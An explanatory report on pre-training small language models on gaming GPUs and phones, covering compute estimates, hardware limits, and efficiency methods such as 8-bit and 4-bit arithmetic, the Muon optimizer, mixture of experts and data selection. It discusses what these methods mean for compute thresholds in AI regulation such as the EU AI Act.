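# Pre-training language models on consumer hardware, and what it means for compute-based oversight of AI

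## What pre-training needs, and why regulators count compute

Pre-training is the first stage of making a large language model, and usually the one that takes the most computation. A developer starts with a neural network whose parameters, or weights, are random numbers. The network processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and at each position predicts the next token. Software measures the error and calculates the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error. A rule called the optimizer then uses the gradient to adjust the weights to reduce the error. After billions or trillions of tokens, the model can continue most kinds of text and has learned grammar, facts and some skill at reasoning and programming. Later stages, such as fine-tuning on worked examples, turn it into an assistant or a specialized model.

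Companies do most pre-training in data centres, on thousands of specialised chips, but small models no longer require this. *Puro-2B* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports pre-training a model with 2 billion parameters on consumer GPUs, the graphics cards sold for gaming PCs. This matters to regulators because several laws decide which models to oversee by their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them.

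### Training a model and running one

A phone that runs a large model was usually not used to train it. *Millie 2* (2026) describes a model with 177 billion parameters that generates about 15 tokens a second on an iPhone 18 Pro with 12 GB of memory. For *An Empirical Study of On-Device Translation for Real-Time Live-Stream Chat* (2026), researchers ran small translation models on five smartphones but trained them on an H100, an NVIDIA data-centre chip. Running a model is less demanding than training it because it needs only the calculation that produces a prediction, and the weights can be kept in memory in a heavily compressed form.

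Phones can do some training as well. Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*, adapted an existing model to one person's product reviews on an iPhone 17 Pro. They left the model's 3 billion weights frozen and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights equal to less than one per cent of the total. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) reports similar training on a model with 8 billion weights, which an iPhone 16 Pro finished overnight. In both cases somebody else had already pre-trained the model. The longest run by Geyko and colleagues covered at most 3 million tokens, compared with 1.4 trillion in Puro-2B's pre-training.

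### Counting the arithmetic

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of such operations per second, and one TFLOP/s is a trillion of them per second. For most language models a rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 comes from counting the operations that involve one weight when the model trains on one token. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, the weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates the gradients, takes about 4 because it needs two matrix products instead of one. One carries the error back to the previous layer, and the other gives the gradient for the weights. The breakdown in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (Xue, Madhyastha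 and colleagues, 2025) fits this count. Matrix multiplication makes up more than 99 per cent of the arithmetic in training the Llama models examined, and its backward part takes twice as long as its forward part.

For a model of 2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of Puro-2B, the rule gives:

6 × (2 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP

In the real training run, Luo and colleagues used 24 cards for 10.43 days at a median of 238 TFLOP/s each, then 96 cards for 7.16 days at 192 TFLOP/s each. Multiplying cards, seconds and speed per card gives about 1.65 × 10^22 FLOP, within 2 per cent of the rule's answer.

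The rule is an approximation. It leaves out the part of the arithmetic that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. For models that use only some of their weights on each token, the parameter count should include only those active weights. Some training runs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later, which adds roughly another forward pass and raises the total from 6 FLOP per parameter and token to about 8. These corrections matter little when the aim is to tell a run of 10^22 FLOP from one of 10^25.

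### Three limits of small hardware

Any chip that can multiply can in principle carry out 1.7 × 10^22 operations. Whether it can finish them in a useful time depends on its arithmetic speed, its memory, and the speed of its links to other chips. The table compares a top gaming card, a data-centre GPU and recent iPhones.

| | RTX 5090 | H200 | Recent iPhone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak arithmetic speed (16-bit on the two GPUs) | 209.5 TFLOP/s | 989.5 TFLOP/s | roughly 2–7 TFLOP/s |
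| Memory | 32 GB | 141 GB | 12 GB, about 6 GB of it usable by one app |
| Speed of reading memory | 1,792 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | about 68–76 GB/s |
| Link to other chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | up to 1.25 GB/s by cable, 0.005–0.01 GB/s for uploads |

Most of the RTX 5090 figures come from NVIDIA, which makes both GPUs, but the card's link speed comes from Luo and colleagues. NVIDIA advertises 1,979 TFLOP/s for the H200, but that number assumes a shortcut for matrices in which half the entries are zero. The table uses the lower figure that applies to ordinary training, as do Luo and colleagues.

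The phone column mixes several devices and number formats, so its figures are useful only for order-of-magnitude comparisons. *iOS as Acceleration* (Chen, 2025) lists 2.3 TFLOP/s for the iPhone 16 Pro's chip, while Xue and colleagues assume 5 to 7 TFLOP/s for mobile devices generally. The memory speed is for the iPhone 17 Pro's chip and comes from TweakTown's *Apple's new A19 Pro vs A19 comparison*. The memory of that chip's successor, the A20 Pro, is 50 per cent faster (Apple, 2026) but still about sixteen times slower than the gaming card's.

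On arithmetic speed alone, the H200 is nearly five times as fast as the RTX 5090, which is 30 to 90 times as fast as a phone. Puro-2B took 22,514 GPU-hours, so a single RTX 5090 working at the same pace would need about two and a half years. A phone can't sustain its peak speed, because it heats up and the operating system slows it down. Geyko and colleagues found that sustained training ran at about half the initial speed. Their phone took about 0.01 seconds per training token, which works out to somewhat under 2 TFLOP/s. At that speed, one phone would need about three centuries to do the arithmetic for Puro-2B.

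Memory is a harder limit, since a model that does not fit cannot train at all without some workaround. Training has to store each weight, its gradient and, with the most common optimizers, two running averages. Xue and colleagues put the total at 16 bytes per parameter. At that rate, a 2-billion-parameter model takes up 32 GB, which fills an RTX 5090 and leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. An H200 would have more than 100 GB to spare. The 6 GB available on a phone could hold at most 375 million parameters during training.

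Sources disagree about that 6 GB limit. Xue and colleagues write that a phone app can typically use no more than 512 MB. Geyko and colleagues increased the load on an iPhone 17 Pro until the system shut their app down, which happened near 6 GB. Their app had special permission from Apple to use extra memory. Their measurement is the better guide for a current high-end iPhone, but older and cheaper phones allow much less.

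The speed of the links between chips matters once a run uses more than one chip. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a copy of the model and works on its own share of the text, and the chips must combine their gradients before every update. For a 2-billion-parameter model with 16-bit gradients, one full set is 4 GB. Ignoring all overheads, two H200s in the same server could transfer it in about a hundredth of a second. Two RTX 5090s would take around seven hundredths, provided their owner has modified the driver software, because NVIDIA disables direct transfers between its gaming cards. The transfer takes about three seconds over a phone's fastest cable, and seven to thirteen minutes over a home or mobile connection that uploads 5 to 10 MB/s. A training run makes many thousands of updates, so a slow link can leave the chips idle most of the time.

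### Where the savings come from

The bill for a training run follows from three quantities:

cost = training compute ÷ FLOP/s achieved × price of chip time

Each can fall separately, and reports of "cheaper training" often run them together.

Better algorithms and data reduce the training compute itself. If an improved optimizer or cleaner training text lets a model reach the same quality after 0.7 trillion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion, the calculation above gives 0.84 × 10^22 FLOP, half as many. A method that reaches the same quality with a smaller model also reduces compute, because it lowers the number of parameters in the rule.

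Using a chip more efficiently raises the FLOP/s achieved, so a training run finishes sooner, but the FLOP count stays the same because the run performs the same multiplications and additions. No run sustains a chip's peak speed. Engineers call the share it achieves its utilisation, and better software raises that share. A smaller number format can raise the peak itself. FP8, which stores each number in 8 bits, doubles the peak speed of an RTX 5090 to 419 TFLOP/s. Smaller formats can even increase the FLOP count slightly. Luo and colleagues found that FP8 made training 1.36 times as fast, but its coarser rounding made a FLOP in FP8 worth only about 98 per cent of a FLOP in the usual 16-bit format. Matching the quality of a 16-bit run therefore takes about 2 per cent more operations, at a much lower price.

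Cheaper chips reduce the price of each operation, but not the number of operations needed for training. Luo and colleagues price an hour on an RTX 5090, a gaming card, at $0.31 and an hour on an H200 at $4.00. At those prices, the gaming card provides about 2.7 times as much peak arithmetic per dollar. The comparison somewhat favours the gaming card because the two prices are calculated differently. NVIDIA's licence terms keep the RTX 5090 off most public rental markets, so its price is the cost of the team's own hardware and electricity spread over five years, whereas the H200 price is what a rental company charges its customers.

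A compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured only by FLOP count, above which a rule applies. Only better algorithms and data can bring a model of a given ability below the threshold, because they reduce the FLOP needed to train it. Doubling utilisation or switching to gaming cards saves a developer money but doesn't change the amount of training compute they have to report.

Heim and Koessler (2024) point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* that when the price of computation falls, smaller and poorer developers can afford training runs above a threshold, which gives the regulator more developers to supervise. Better algorithms, by contrast, let more capable models stay below the threshold.

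### Why regulators count compute at all

Regulators would like to measure how dangerous a model is, but nobody can measure that directly. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, or count its users until it is released. Training compute is available earlier, because a developer who has chosen the number of parameters and tokens can calculate it with the rule above before buying or renting any chips. Heim and Koessler note that companies make such estimates anyway, because large runs cost millions of dollars.

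Training compute is also a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Scaling laws describe how a model's ability to predict text improves with the compute that goes into it. Better prediction tends to bring better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm in the wrong hands. Each of these links holds only on average, so Heim and Koessler call training compute a very crude proxy for risk and want regulators to use it as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25 FLOP. Puro-2B is below that threshold by a factor of about 600.

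Training compute is a practical filter because it is a single number that outsiders can check. One A100, an older data-centre chip, running for a week at its peak speed performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, so a cloud company that knows how many chips a customer used, and for how long, can estimate the total without seeing the customer's data or model. Compute is also harder to game than a test score. A developer can train a model to do better or worse on a particular test, but cutting the training compute makes the model itself worse unless the training methods improve. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that gains in algorithmic efficiency are a challenge for thresholds, but they argue that the change is gradual and that regulators can revise the number.

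Regulators can also oversee AI through its hardware. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts chips, which are physical objects that their owners can count, sell or switch off, with datasets and algorithms, which anyone can copy at almost no cost once they are public. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips in one place. Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, which is hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds, and NVIDIA had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs. A government that can influence these companies can learn who is buying chips, or stop a sale.

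These arguments concern data-centre chips at industrial scale. Sastry and colleagues recommend leaving small-scale computing out of such controls, partly to protect the privacy of ordinary users. They expected phone chips to run AI models but not to train the most powerful ones, which need fast connections between chips. The link speeds in the table support this expectation. Sastry and colleagues also say that better algorithms, better hardware and training spread across many sites could undermine their approach.

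Better algorithms and data could let developers build models with dangerous abilities using too little training compute to reach any regulatory threshold. If they can also train these models on gaming cards or pooled home devices, regulators who monitor data centres and sales of specialised chips may not notice.

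## Laboratory reports: methods that lower the cost of training a model

Small teams take most of their training methods from technical reports by AI companies, which can afford to test ideas on billions of weights and trillions of tokens. Puro-2B, for example, combines 8-bit arithmetic, a variant of the Muon optimizer, and data selection guided by small experiments. Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which needs fewer FLOP but is harder to fit on gaming cards.

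A laboratory report is good evidence that a method works at a given size, because the finished model exists and outsiders can often download and test it. It is weaker evidence of how much the method saves, because the company chooses which older method to compare against and how carefully to tune it, and companies seldom publish failed runs.

The table shows what each method saves. Only the FLOP column matters for a compute threshold.

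| Method | Training compute (FLOP) | Time per FLOP | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and 4-bit arithmetic | same or slightly more | less | less |
| Muon optimizer | less | slightly more | less |
| Mixture of experts | less | more, because chips exchange more data | more |
| Data selection | less | same | same |

### Eight-bit arithmetic

Computers store most numbers in a form like scientific notation. One bit gives the sign, a few exponent bits give the rough size, and the remaining bits give the digits. The usual 16-bit training format, BF16, covers a very wide range. The FP8 format now most common in training has 4 exponent bits and 3 digit bits, and its largest value is 448.

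Numbers in a neural network often fall outside the range that FP8 can represent, so the software divides them by a scale factor before rounding and multiplies by it afterwards. Older FP8 methods often used one factor for a whole matrix, chosen so that the largest entry would just fit. A single extreme value then made the ordinary entries so small that the format rounded them to zero.

The Chinese company DeepSeek largely solved this problem by using many more scale factors. Its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one factor for every 128 activations of a token and one for every 128 × 128 square of weights, so that an extreme value spoils only its own small group. A matrix multiplication then works as follows:

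1. The software finds the largest value in each group and calculates the group's scale factor from it.
2. It divides the group by that factor and rounds the results to FP8.
3. The GPU multiplies the FP8 numbers and adds up the products.
4. After every 128 products, the GPU multiplies the partial sum by the scale factors and adds it to a 32-bit running total.

The last step makes up for a weakness in DeepSeek's H800 chips, which kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding FP8 products. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of nearly 2 per cent.

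DeepSeek used FP8 for the three large multiplications in each linear layer, one in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. In theory this doubles their speed, and storing activations in 8 bits saves memory. More sensitive parts, such as attention and the output layer, stayed in 16 or 32 bits. The master copy of the weights also stayed in 16 or 32 bits, because many updates are too small to change an 8-bit number.

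To check how FP8 affected quality, DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16 for about a trillion tokens each. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) gives their sizes as 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. The loss, which measures prediction error, differed by less than 0.25 per cent between the two formats. DeepSeek then trained the full model, with 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens and never had to return to an earlier saved copy.

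The full training took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $5.576 million. That figure excludes earlier research and test runs, so it is closer to the cost of repeating the training than of developing the model.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) treats DeepSeek's need for custom code as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. The paper also warns that a new method might match BF16 only on the familiar models and settings its developers tested. Puro-2B's developers made their own comparison on gaming cards and measured the small loss described earlier.

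### Four-bit arithmetic

NVIDIA's newer chips can also train models with 4-bit numbers. Its NVFP4 format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a plus or minus sign. NVIDIA reports in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) that the arithmetic runs at two to three times the speed of FP8 and uses about half the memory for the numbers being multiplied.

With so few values, groups have to be much smaller. NVFP4 uses groups of 16 numbers and divides each group by a scale factor that turns its largest number into 6. If the largest number is 12, the scale factor is 2, and a 4 in the same group becomes 2, which the format can represent exactly. If the group also contained an outlier of 120, the scale factor would be 20, and the 4 would become 0.2 and round to zero.

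Small groups alone are not enough to keep training stable, so NVIDIA added four safeguards:

- The most sensitive layers stay in 16 bits. When every linear layer used 4 bits, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling. In its main test NVIDIA kept 16 per cent of the linear layers in BF16, most of them near the end of the network.
- A Hadamard transform spreads outliers across their neighbours by adding and subtracting the numbers in a group. For example, it can turn (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4), which is easier to scale. As *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) explains, applying the same transform to both matrices leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding.
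- Gradients round up or down at random. Ordinary rounding always turns 2.2 into 2, and over many updates such errors can add up in one direction. Stochastic rounding turns 2.2 into 2 four times out of five and into 3 the rest of the time, so the average is correct.
- Weights share a scale factor across a 16 × 16 square. The forward pass reads a weight matrix by rows and the backward pass reads it by columns. With a square group, both passes use the same rounded weights.

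NVIDIA tested the method by training a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens, and trained an 8-bit (FP8) version for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 per cent and the 8-bit model 62.62. The 4-bit model did worse on programming, scoring 55.91 against 59.11 on one test, although NVIDIA suspects that noise explains part of the gap. The 4-bit model's loss was less than 1 per cent higher than the 8-bit model's for most of the run and slightly over 1.5 per cent higher at the end.

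Closing a loss gap of that size may take much more training. In a second experiment, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, NVIDIA compared NVFP4 with MXFP4, a 4-bit format that has larger groups and coarser scale factors. The final loss was about 1.5 per cent higher than in 16-bit training with NVFP4 and about 2.5 per cent higher with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36 per cent more tokens to match NVFP4. If the relationship between loss and tokens is similar elsewhere, NVFP4 would also need many more tokens to match 16-bit training. The run could still finish sooner, but it would use more FLOP. NVIDIA was studying the method rather than its speed, so the report doesn't show how much time 4-bit training saved in practice.

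NVIDIA has since used the method on much larger models, one with 120 billion parameters trained on 25 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026) and one with 550 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026). To test the method on the larger model, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in the run, trained each copy for another 74 billion tokens in BF16, and compared the copies with the original. The average gap was below 0.4 per cent. NVIDIA did not train a complete 16-bit version, so the test is indirect and relies on earlier findings that a late switch to 16 bits recovers most of the lost quality.

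The Nemotron 3 Ultra report is also unusually open about failures. Training diverged after about 8 trillion tokens because engineers had started adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32 to speed up data transfers. They returned to an earlier copy of the model and restored the 32-bit sums. Training diverged again at about 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA never found the cause. Switching the whole model to 16 bits didn't help, which suggests that 4-bit arithmetic was not the cause. The team went back to the model as it was at 15 trillion tokens, began reducing the size of the updates early, and ended the run at 20 trillion. A small team might not have the money to repeat a trillion tokens of training.

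### The Muon optimizer

AdamW, the standard optimizer for years, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient squared. It divides the first by the square root of the second, so each weight gets its own step size. It does not use the weight's position in its matrix.

Muon, which came out of a public contest to train a small model quickly, updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps one running average of the gradient, the momentum matrix M. Like any matrix, M can be written as a product of three others:

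M = U Σ Vᵀ

U and V describe separate directions in which the weights could change, and Σ holds the strength of each direction. A few strong directions usually dominate. Muon removes Σ and uses U Vᵀ as the update, which gives every direction about the same strength. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) explains that this stops the weights from changing along only a few dominant directions.

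Calculating U and V exactly would take too long. Muon instead divides M by its overall size to get a starting matrix X, and then applies this formula five times:

X ← 3.4445 X − 4.7750 (XXᵀ)X + 2.0315 (XXᵀ)²X

The formula changes only the strengths of the directions. A direction with strength 0.1 moves to 0.34 after one pass, 0.99 after two, and about 0.71 after all five. A direction that starts a tenth as strong, at 0.01, ends at about 0.70, so the two have almost the same influence on the update.

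Muon also saves memory because it stores one running average per parameter instead of AdamW's two. If each number takes 4 bytes, the training state falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 12, so a 2-billion-parameter model needs roughly 24 GB instead of 32 GB. The real saving is a little smaller because developers usually keep AdamW for some parts of the model, such as the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors.

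Liu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, found that the original version of Muon lost its advantage in longer runs because some weights grew too large. They fixed this by shrinking the weights slightly at every step and adjusting the size of each update to the shape of its matrix. In their scaling experiments, the improved Muon matched AdamW with about 52 per cent as much training compute. They then used it to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. A second paper, *Muon* (2025), reported 48 to 52 per cent.

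Other researchers measured much smaller savings. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many studies had compared new optimizers with a poorly tuned AdamW. They took a widely copied AdamW recipe for a 100-million-parameter model and changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of the updates. This made training up to twice as fast.

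Wen and colleagues tuned AdamW and ten other optimizers separately. They measured the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an old method's result. For the best optimizers, including Muon, the gain over AdamW was 1.4 at 0.1 billion parameters, a saving of about 29 per cent, but only 1.1 at 1.2 billion, a saving of about 9 per cent.

The decline with size may be partly a tuning problem, because the best settings change as a model grows. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports a steady gain of about 1.4 from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters when a fixed rule adjusts the settings to the model's width. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026) confirms a speed-up of only about 10 per cent for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters,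 but reports 20 to 30 per cent for MuonH, a variant that holds the overall size of each weight matrix fixed and was used for Puro-2B.

These tests make a saving of 10 to 30 per cent a safer assumption than Moonshot's 48 per cent. The estimate is less certain for small models trained on a lot of text. Wen and colleagues tested up to about 160 tokens per parameter, and at the highest ratios two other optimizers did better than Muon. MuonH's advantage grew with longer training, but those tests stopped at the same ratio. Puro-2B was trained on about 700 tokens per parameter.

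Muon's advantage over AdamW is clearest with large batches, where the model processes many tokens before each update. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, NVIDIA, 2026) tested models with up to 72 billion parameters. Muon beat AdamW throughout and kept working well with batches of up to 100 million tokens, where AdamW got worse. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) found a similar pattern in models with up to 4 billion parameters. Large batches could also help small teams, because fewer updates mean fewer exchanges of gradients over the slow links between gaming cards.

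The extra time that Muon's calculations take depends on the software and the size of the run. *When Does Muon Actually Win* (2026) compares Muon with AdamW on small language models. Muon won every comparison with equal amounts of text, but AdamW won on time because the standard Muon code took up more than half of the training time. In an NVIDIA test with optimized software on 256 data-centre GPUs, the speed of the model's own calculations fell by only 2 per cent, from 1,051 to 1,029 TFLOP/s per chip. Muon's extra work depends on the size of the weight matrices and not on the number of tokens, so it takes up a smaller share of the training time when batches are large. A small team using small batches and the standard code could use fewer FLOP with Muon than with AdamW and still finish later.

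Large developers have adopted Muon despite the disagreement over its benefits. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes using it for most of the model, and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) adds a version that treats each attention head separately. PyTorch, which publishes widely used training software, lists Kimi K2, GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 among the models trained with Muon or a variant. Their developers had a lot of money at stake, so their choice is good evidence that Muon works in very large runs, though it doesn't establish how much compute they saved.

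### Mixture-of-experts models

An ordinary "dense" model uses every weight to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the largest part of most layers with many smaller networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token.

In DeepSeek-V3, each mixture-of-experts layer has 256 experts to choose from. A router compares each token's vector with a vector for each expert and selects the eight closest matches. The layer runs those eight, plus one shared expert that processes every token, and adds up their outputs, giving more weight to the better matches, so only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters are active for any one token.

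With only the active parameters counted, the compute rule gives:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A dense model with DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters would need about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train on the same text, six times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 itself comes to about a third of the threshold. Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 55 billion active parameters, comes to about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, also below the threshold.

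The eighteenfold difference for DeepSeek-V3 overstates the saving, because a dense model could probably match its quality with far fewer than 671 billion parameters. The fair comparison would be with a dense model of equal quality, but we can't work out how large that model would be from the parameter counts that DeepSeek and NVIDIA advertise.

With this design, training can also go wrong if the router keeps choosing the same experts, because those experts become a bottleneck and the others learn little. To prevent this, DeepSeek adjusts the router's scores after every update, lowering the score of any overloaded expert and raising the score of any underused one. The adjustment affects only which experts the router selects, not how much their outputs count.

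Balancing can still fail in a large run. NVIDIA found that by 12 trillion tokens, the busiest expert in one layer of Nemotron 3 Ultra was receiving about 12 times an even share of the tokens. Experts that receive almost no tokens get almost no training. The imbalance grew along with the model's instability, but NVIDIA could not show that one caused the other.

Memory is the main obstacle for small teams, because all the experts have to be stored, including the idle ones. A model with 20 billion parameters, of which 2 billion are active, would need about as much arithmetic per token as Puro-2B. But at 16 bytes per parameter, it would take up 320 GB, the entire memory of ten RTX 5090s, before counting activations.

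Large models spread their experts over many chips, so tokens also have to travel between chips in every layer that contains experts. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic, even though its chips had much faster links than gaming cards do. Luo and colleagues chose a dense design for Puro-2B.

### Data selection

A developer can also save compute by training on less text, if the text is better. *IronLLM* (Yang, Jiao et al., 2026) describes a model with 654 million parameters that the Chinese carmaker Xpeng built for robots and vehicles. Xpeng started with a pool of nearly 20 trillion tokens and trained the model on 6.2 trillion. Alibaba used 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models, one of which is about the same size as Xpeng's.

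Yang and colleagues scored the text with their own quality models and a set of rules. They discarded the worst documents, improved the middling ones, and used the best as source material for synthetic text. They then sorted the documents by subject and ran experiments to find a good mixture. Training began with 4.2 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. Two further stages, each of a trillion tokens, contained more mathematics, code and synthetic text. Whenever tests showed a weakness, the team looked for gaps in the data and added text to fill them.

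The IronLLM base model scored higher than the similar-sized Qwen3 base model on nine of 19 tests and lower on ten. It did better on general knowledge and school mathematics, and worse on programming. By the compute rule, its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and training the same model on 36 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Better data may not explain the whole difference. IronLLM also has a newer architecture, and its developers averaged several saved copies of the model during training. In one comparison, averaging alone raised a mathematics score from 50.3 to 57.9. It is also unclear whether a model this small needed all 36 trillion of Qwen3's training tokens to reach its scores. The 6.2 trillion token count excludes the work of scoring the original pool, rewriting documents and generating synthetic text, much of which requires running other AI models.

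Test scores can also exaggerate the benefits of data selection. For the Nemotron models, NVIDIA generated questions and answers from the training portions of many public tests. Adding this material during 100 billion tokens of extra training raised a model's score on GPQA, a science test, from 30.8 to 41.9, while its average mathematics score hardly changed. The model may have learned some science, but it also practised the style of question used in the test. Yang and colleagues say they limited instruction-style text in pre-training for a related reason. They also checked their data for test questions. Removing the overlaps changed the score by less than 2.5 points on most tests.

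Meta used a more automated method for MobileLLM-Pro, a model with 1.08 billion parameters. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (Huber, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a single simulated training run that estimated how useful each source of text would be. In the simulation, very simple language models represented subjects such as code and mathematics. The software measured how much each piece of text improved their predictions, and a small neural network used those measurements to estimate how much the text would benefit the real model. Educational web pages received about 90 per cent of the final weight. After 1.4 trillion tokens of main training and some shorter stages, MobileLLM-Pro outperformed comparable models from Google and Meta on a set of 11 tests.

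MobileLLM-Pro also learned from a much larger model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, by imitating the probabilities Scout assigned to every possible next token at each position in the text. This technique, called distillation, provides far more information than the single correct token, so the result doesn't show how well a model could perform if trained on 1.4 trillion well-chosen tokens without it.

Distillation also adds computation that the usual rule leaves out. MobileLLM-Pro's main training comes to about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Its teacher, Llama 4 Scout, has 17 billion active parameters, and a forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter per token. Running the teacher over the same text would therefore take about 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly five times as much, not counting the compute Meta used to train it.

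## Measurements on single graphics cards: fitting training into small memory

A laboratory can spread a model over hundreds of chips, but a single gaming card has only 16 to 32 GB of memory. Researchers have found several ways to fit larger models into that memory. Most of their papers measure how much memory a method uses and how fast it runs, often over a short stretch of training.

### The memory budget

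The usual figure of 16 bytes per parameter comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019), and *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses it. For a model with 7 billion parameters, it breaks down as follows:

| Item | Bytes per parameter | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the arithmetic (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
| Gradients (16-bit) | 2 | 14 GB |
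| Master copy of the weights (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of the gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Running average of the squared gradient (32-bit) | 4 | 28 GB |
| Total | 16 | 112 GB |

Training entirely in 32 bits also takes 16 bytes per parameter, because it needs no second copy of the weights. Switching to 16-bit arithmetic speeds up training but does not change this total.

Activations take additional memory, which grows with the amount of text the card processes at once. Rajbhandari and colleagues give the example of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which needs 24 GB by the count above. Processing 32 passages of about 1,000 tokens each takes another 60 GB. Some memory is also wasted in gaps too small to use. In extreme cases, training ran out of memory with more than 30 per cent still free.

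Later papers often start from a lower total. *MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 bytes per parameter because it leaves out the 32-bit master copy. *GaLore* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps everything in 16 bits, which comes to 8 bytes. If a paper claims to halve the memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, the starting figure could therefore be 112, 84 or 56 GB.

### Recomputing activations

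Training software normally keeps the activations of every layer until the backward pass has used them. With recomputation, it keeps only a few and recalculates the others when the backward pass needs them, which increases the arithmetic by up to a third. In the example from Rajbhandari and colleagues, this reduces the memory for activations from 60 GB to about 8 GB. It doesn't reduce accuracy, because the card recalculates the same numbers.

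The software can also recompute only the steps between matrix multiplications that involve little arithmetic, such as normalisation. This takes less time than recomputing everything, but it frees less memory.

### Moving training state to main memory

A computer's main memory is cheaper than a graphics card's and can be much larger, but the link between the two is slow. *ZeRO-Offload* (2021) describes a way to keep the optimizer's data there. *Fast and Memory Efficient Offload Training Framework with Hybrid XPU Computation* (2026) sets out the steps:

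1. The computer copies the latest weights to the graphics card.
2. The card runs the forward and backward passes.
3. During the backward pass, the card sends gradients to main memory as they become ready.
4. The computer's main processor runs the optimizer and updates the weights.

The main processor is much slower than the card, but the optimizer does little arithmetic for each number it reads, so sending its data to the card and back would take longer than doing the work on the processor.

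The card still has to hold the weights and gradients, which for a 7-billion-parameter model take 28 GB. MegaTrain avoids this by sending the weights to the card one layer at a time. While the card works on one layer, the next layer's weights arrive and the previous layer's gradients leave. In a test on a data-centre chip, turning off this overlap made training 31 per cent slower.

MegaTrain processed 768 tokens a second with a 7-billion-parameter model and 341 with a 14-billion-parameter model on an RTX 3090, a 2020 gaming card with 24 GB of memory. An older offloading program was about a fifth slower on the smaller model and ran out of memory on the larger one. Yuan and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter model used 56.7 GB of main memory, but their count of 12 bytes per parameter implies about 91 GB, so the measurement may be incomplete.

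Offloading should not affect accuracy either, since it changes only where the numbers are stored. Yuan and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning existing models on mathematics problems. The 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned with MegaTrain got 88.99 per cent right, against 88.93 per cent with the older program.

### Storing numbers in fewer bits

The optimizer's data takes up most of the 16 bytes, so it offers the largest saving. *FlashOptim* (2026) describes storing AdamW's two running averages in 8 bits each and the master weights in 24. Before rounding the averages, the software reshapes their range so that 8 bits can represent both small and large values. The smaller formats cut the memory per parameter by more than half, and the loss matched ordinary training in tests on images and text. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the total would fall below 56 GB, still too much for any single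 gaming card.

### Low-rank and masked gradients

GaLore saves memory by simplifying the gradients. A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has a gradient with 16.8 million entries, but Zhao and colleagues argue that much of its information lies in a small number of directions. Their method tracks only those directions:

1. Every 200 updates or so, the software breaks down the current gradient G into its directions and stores the strongest ones in a matrix P.
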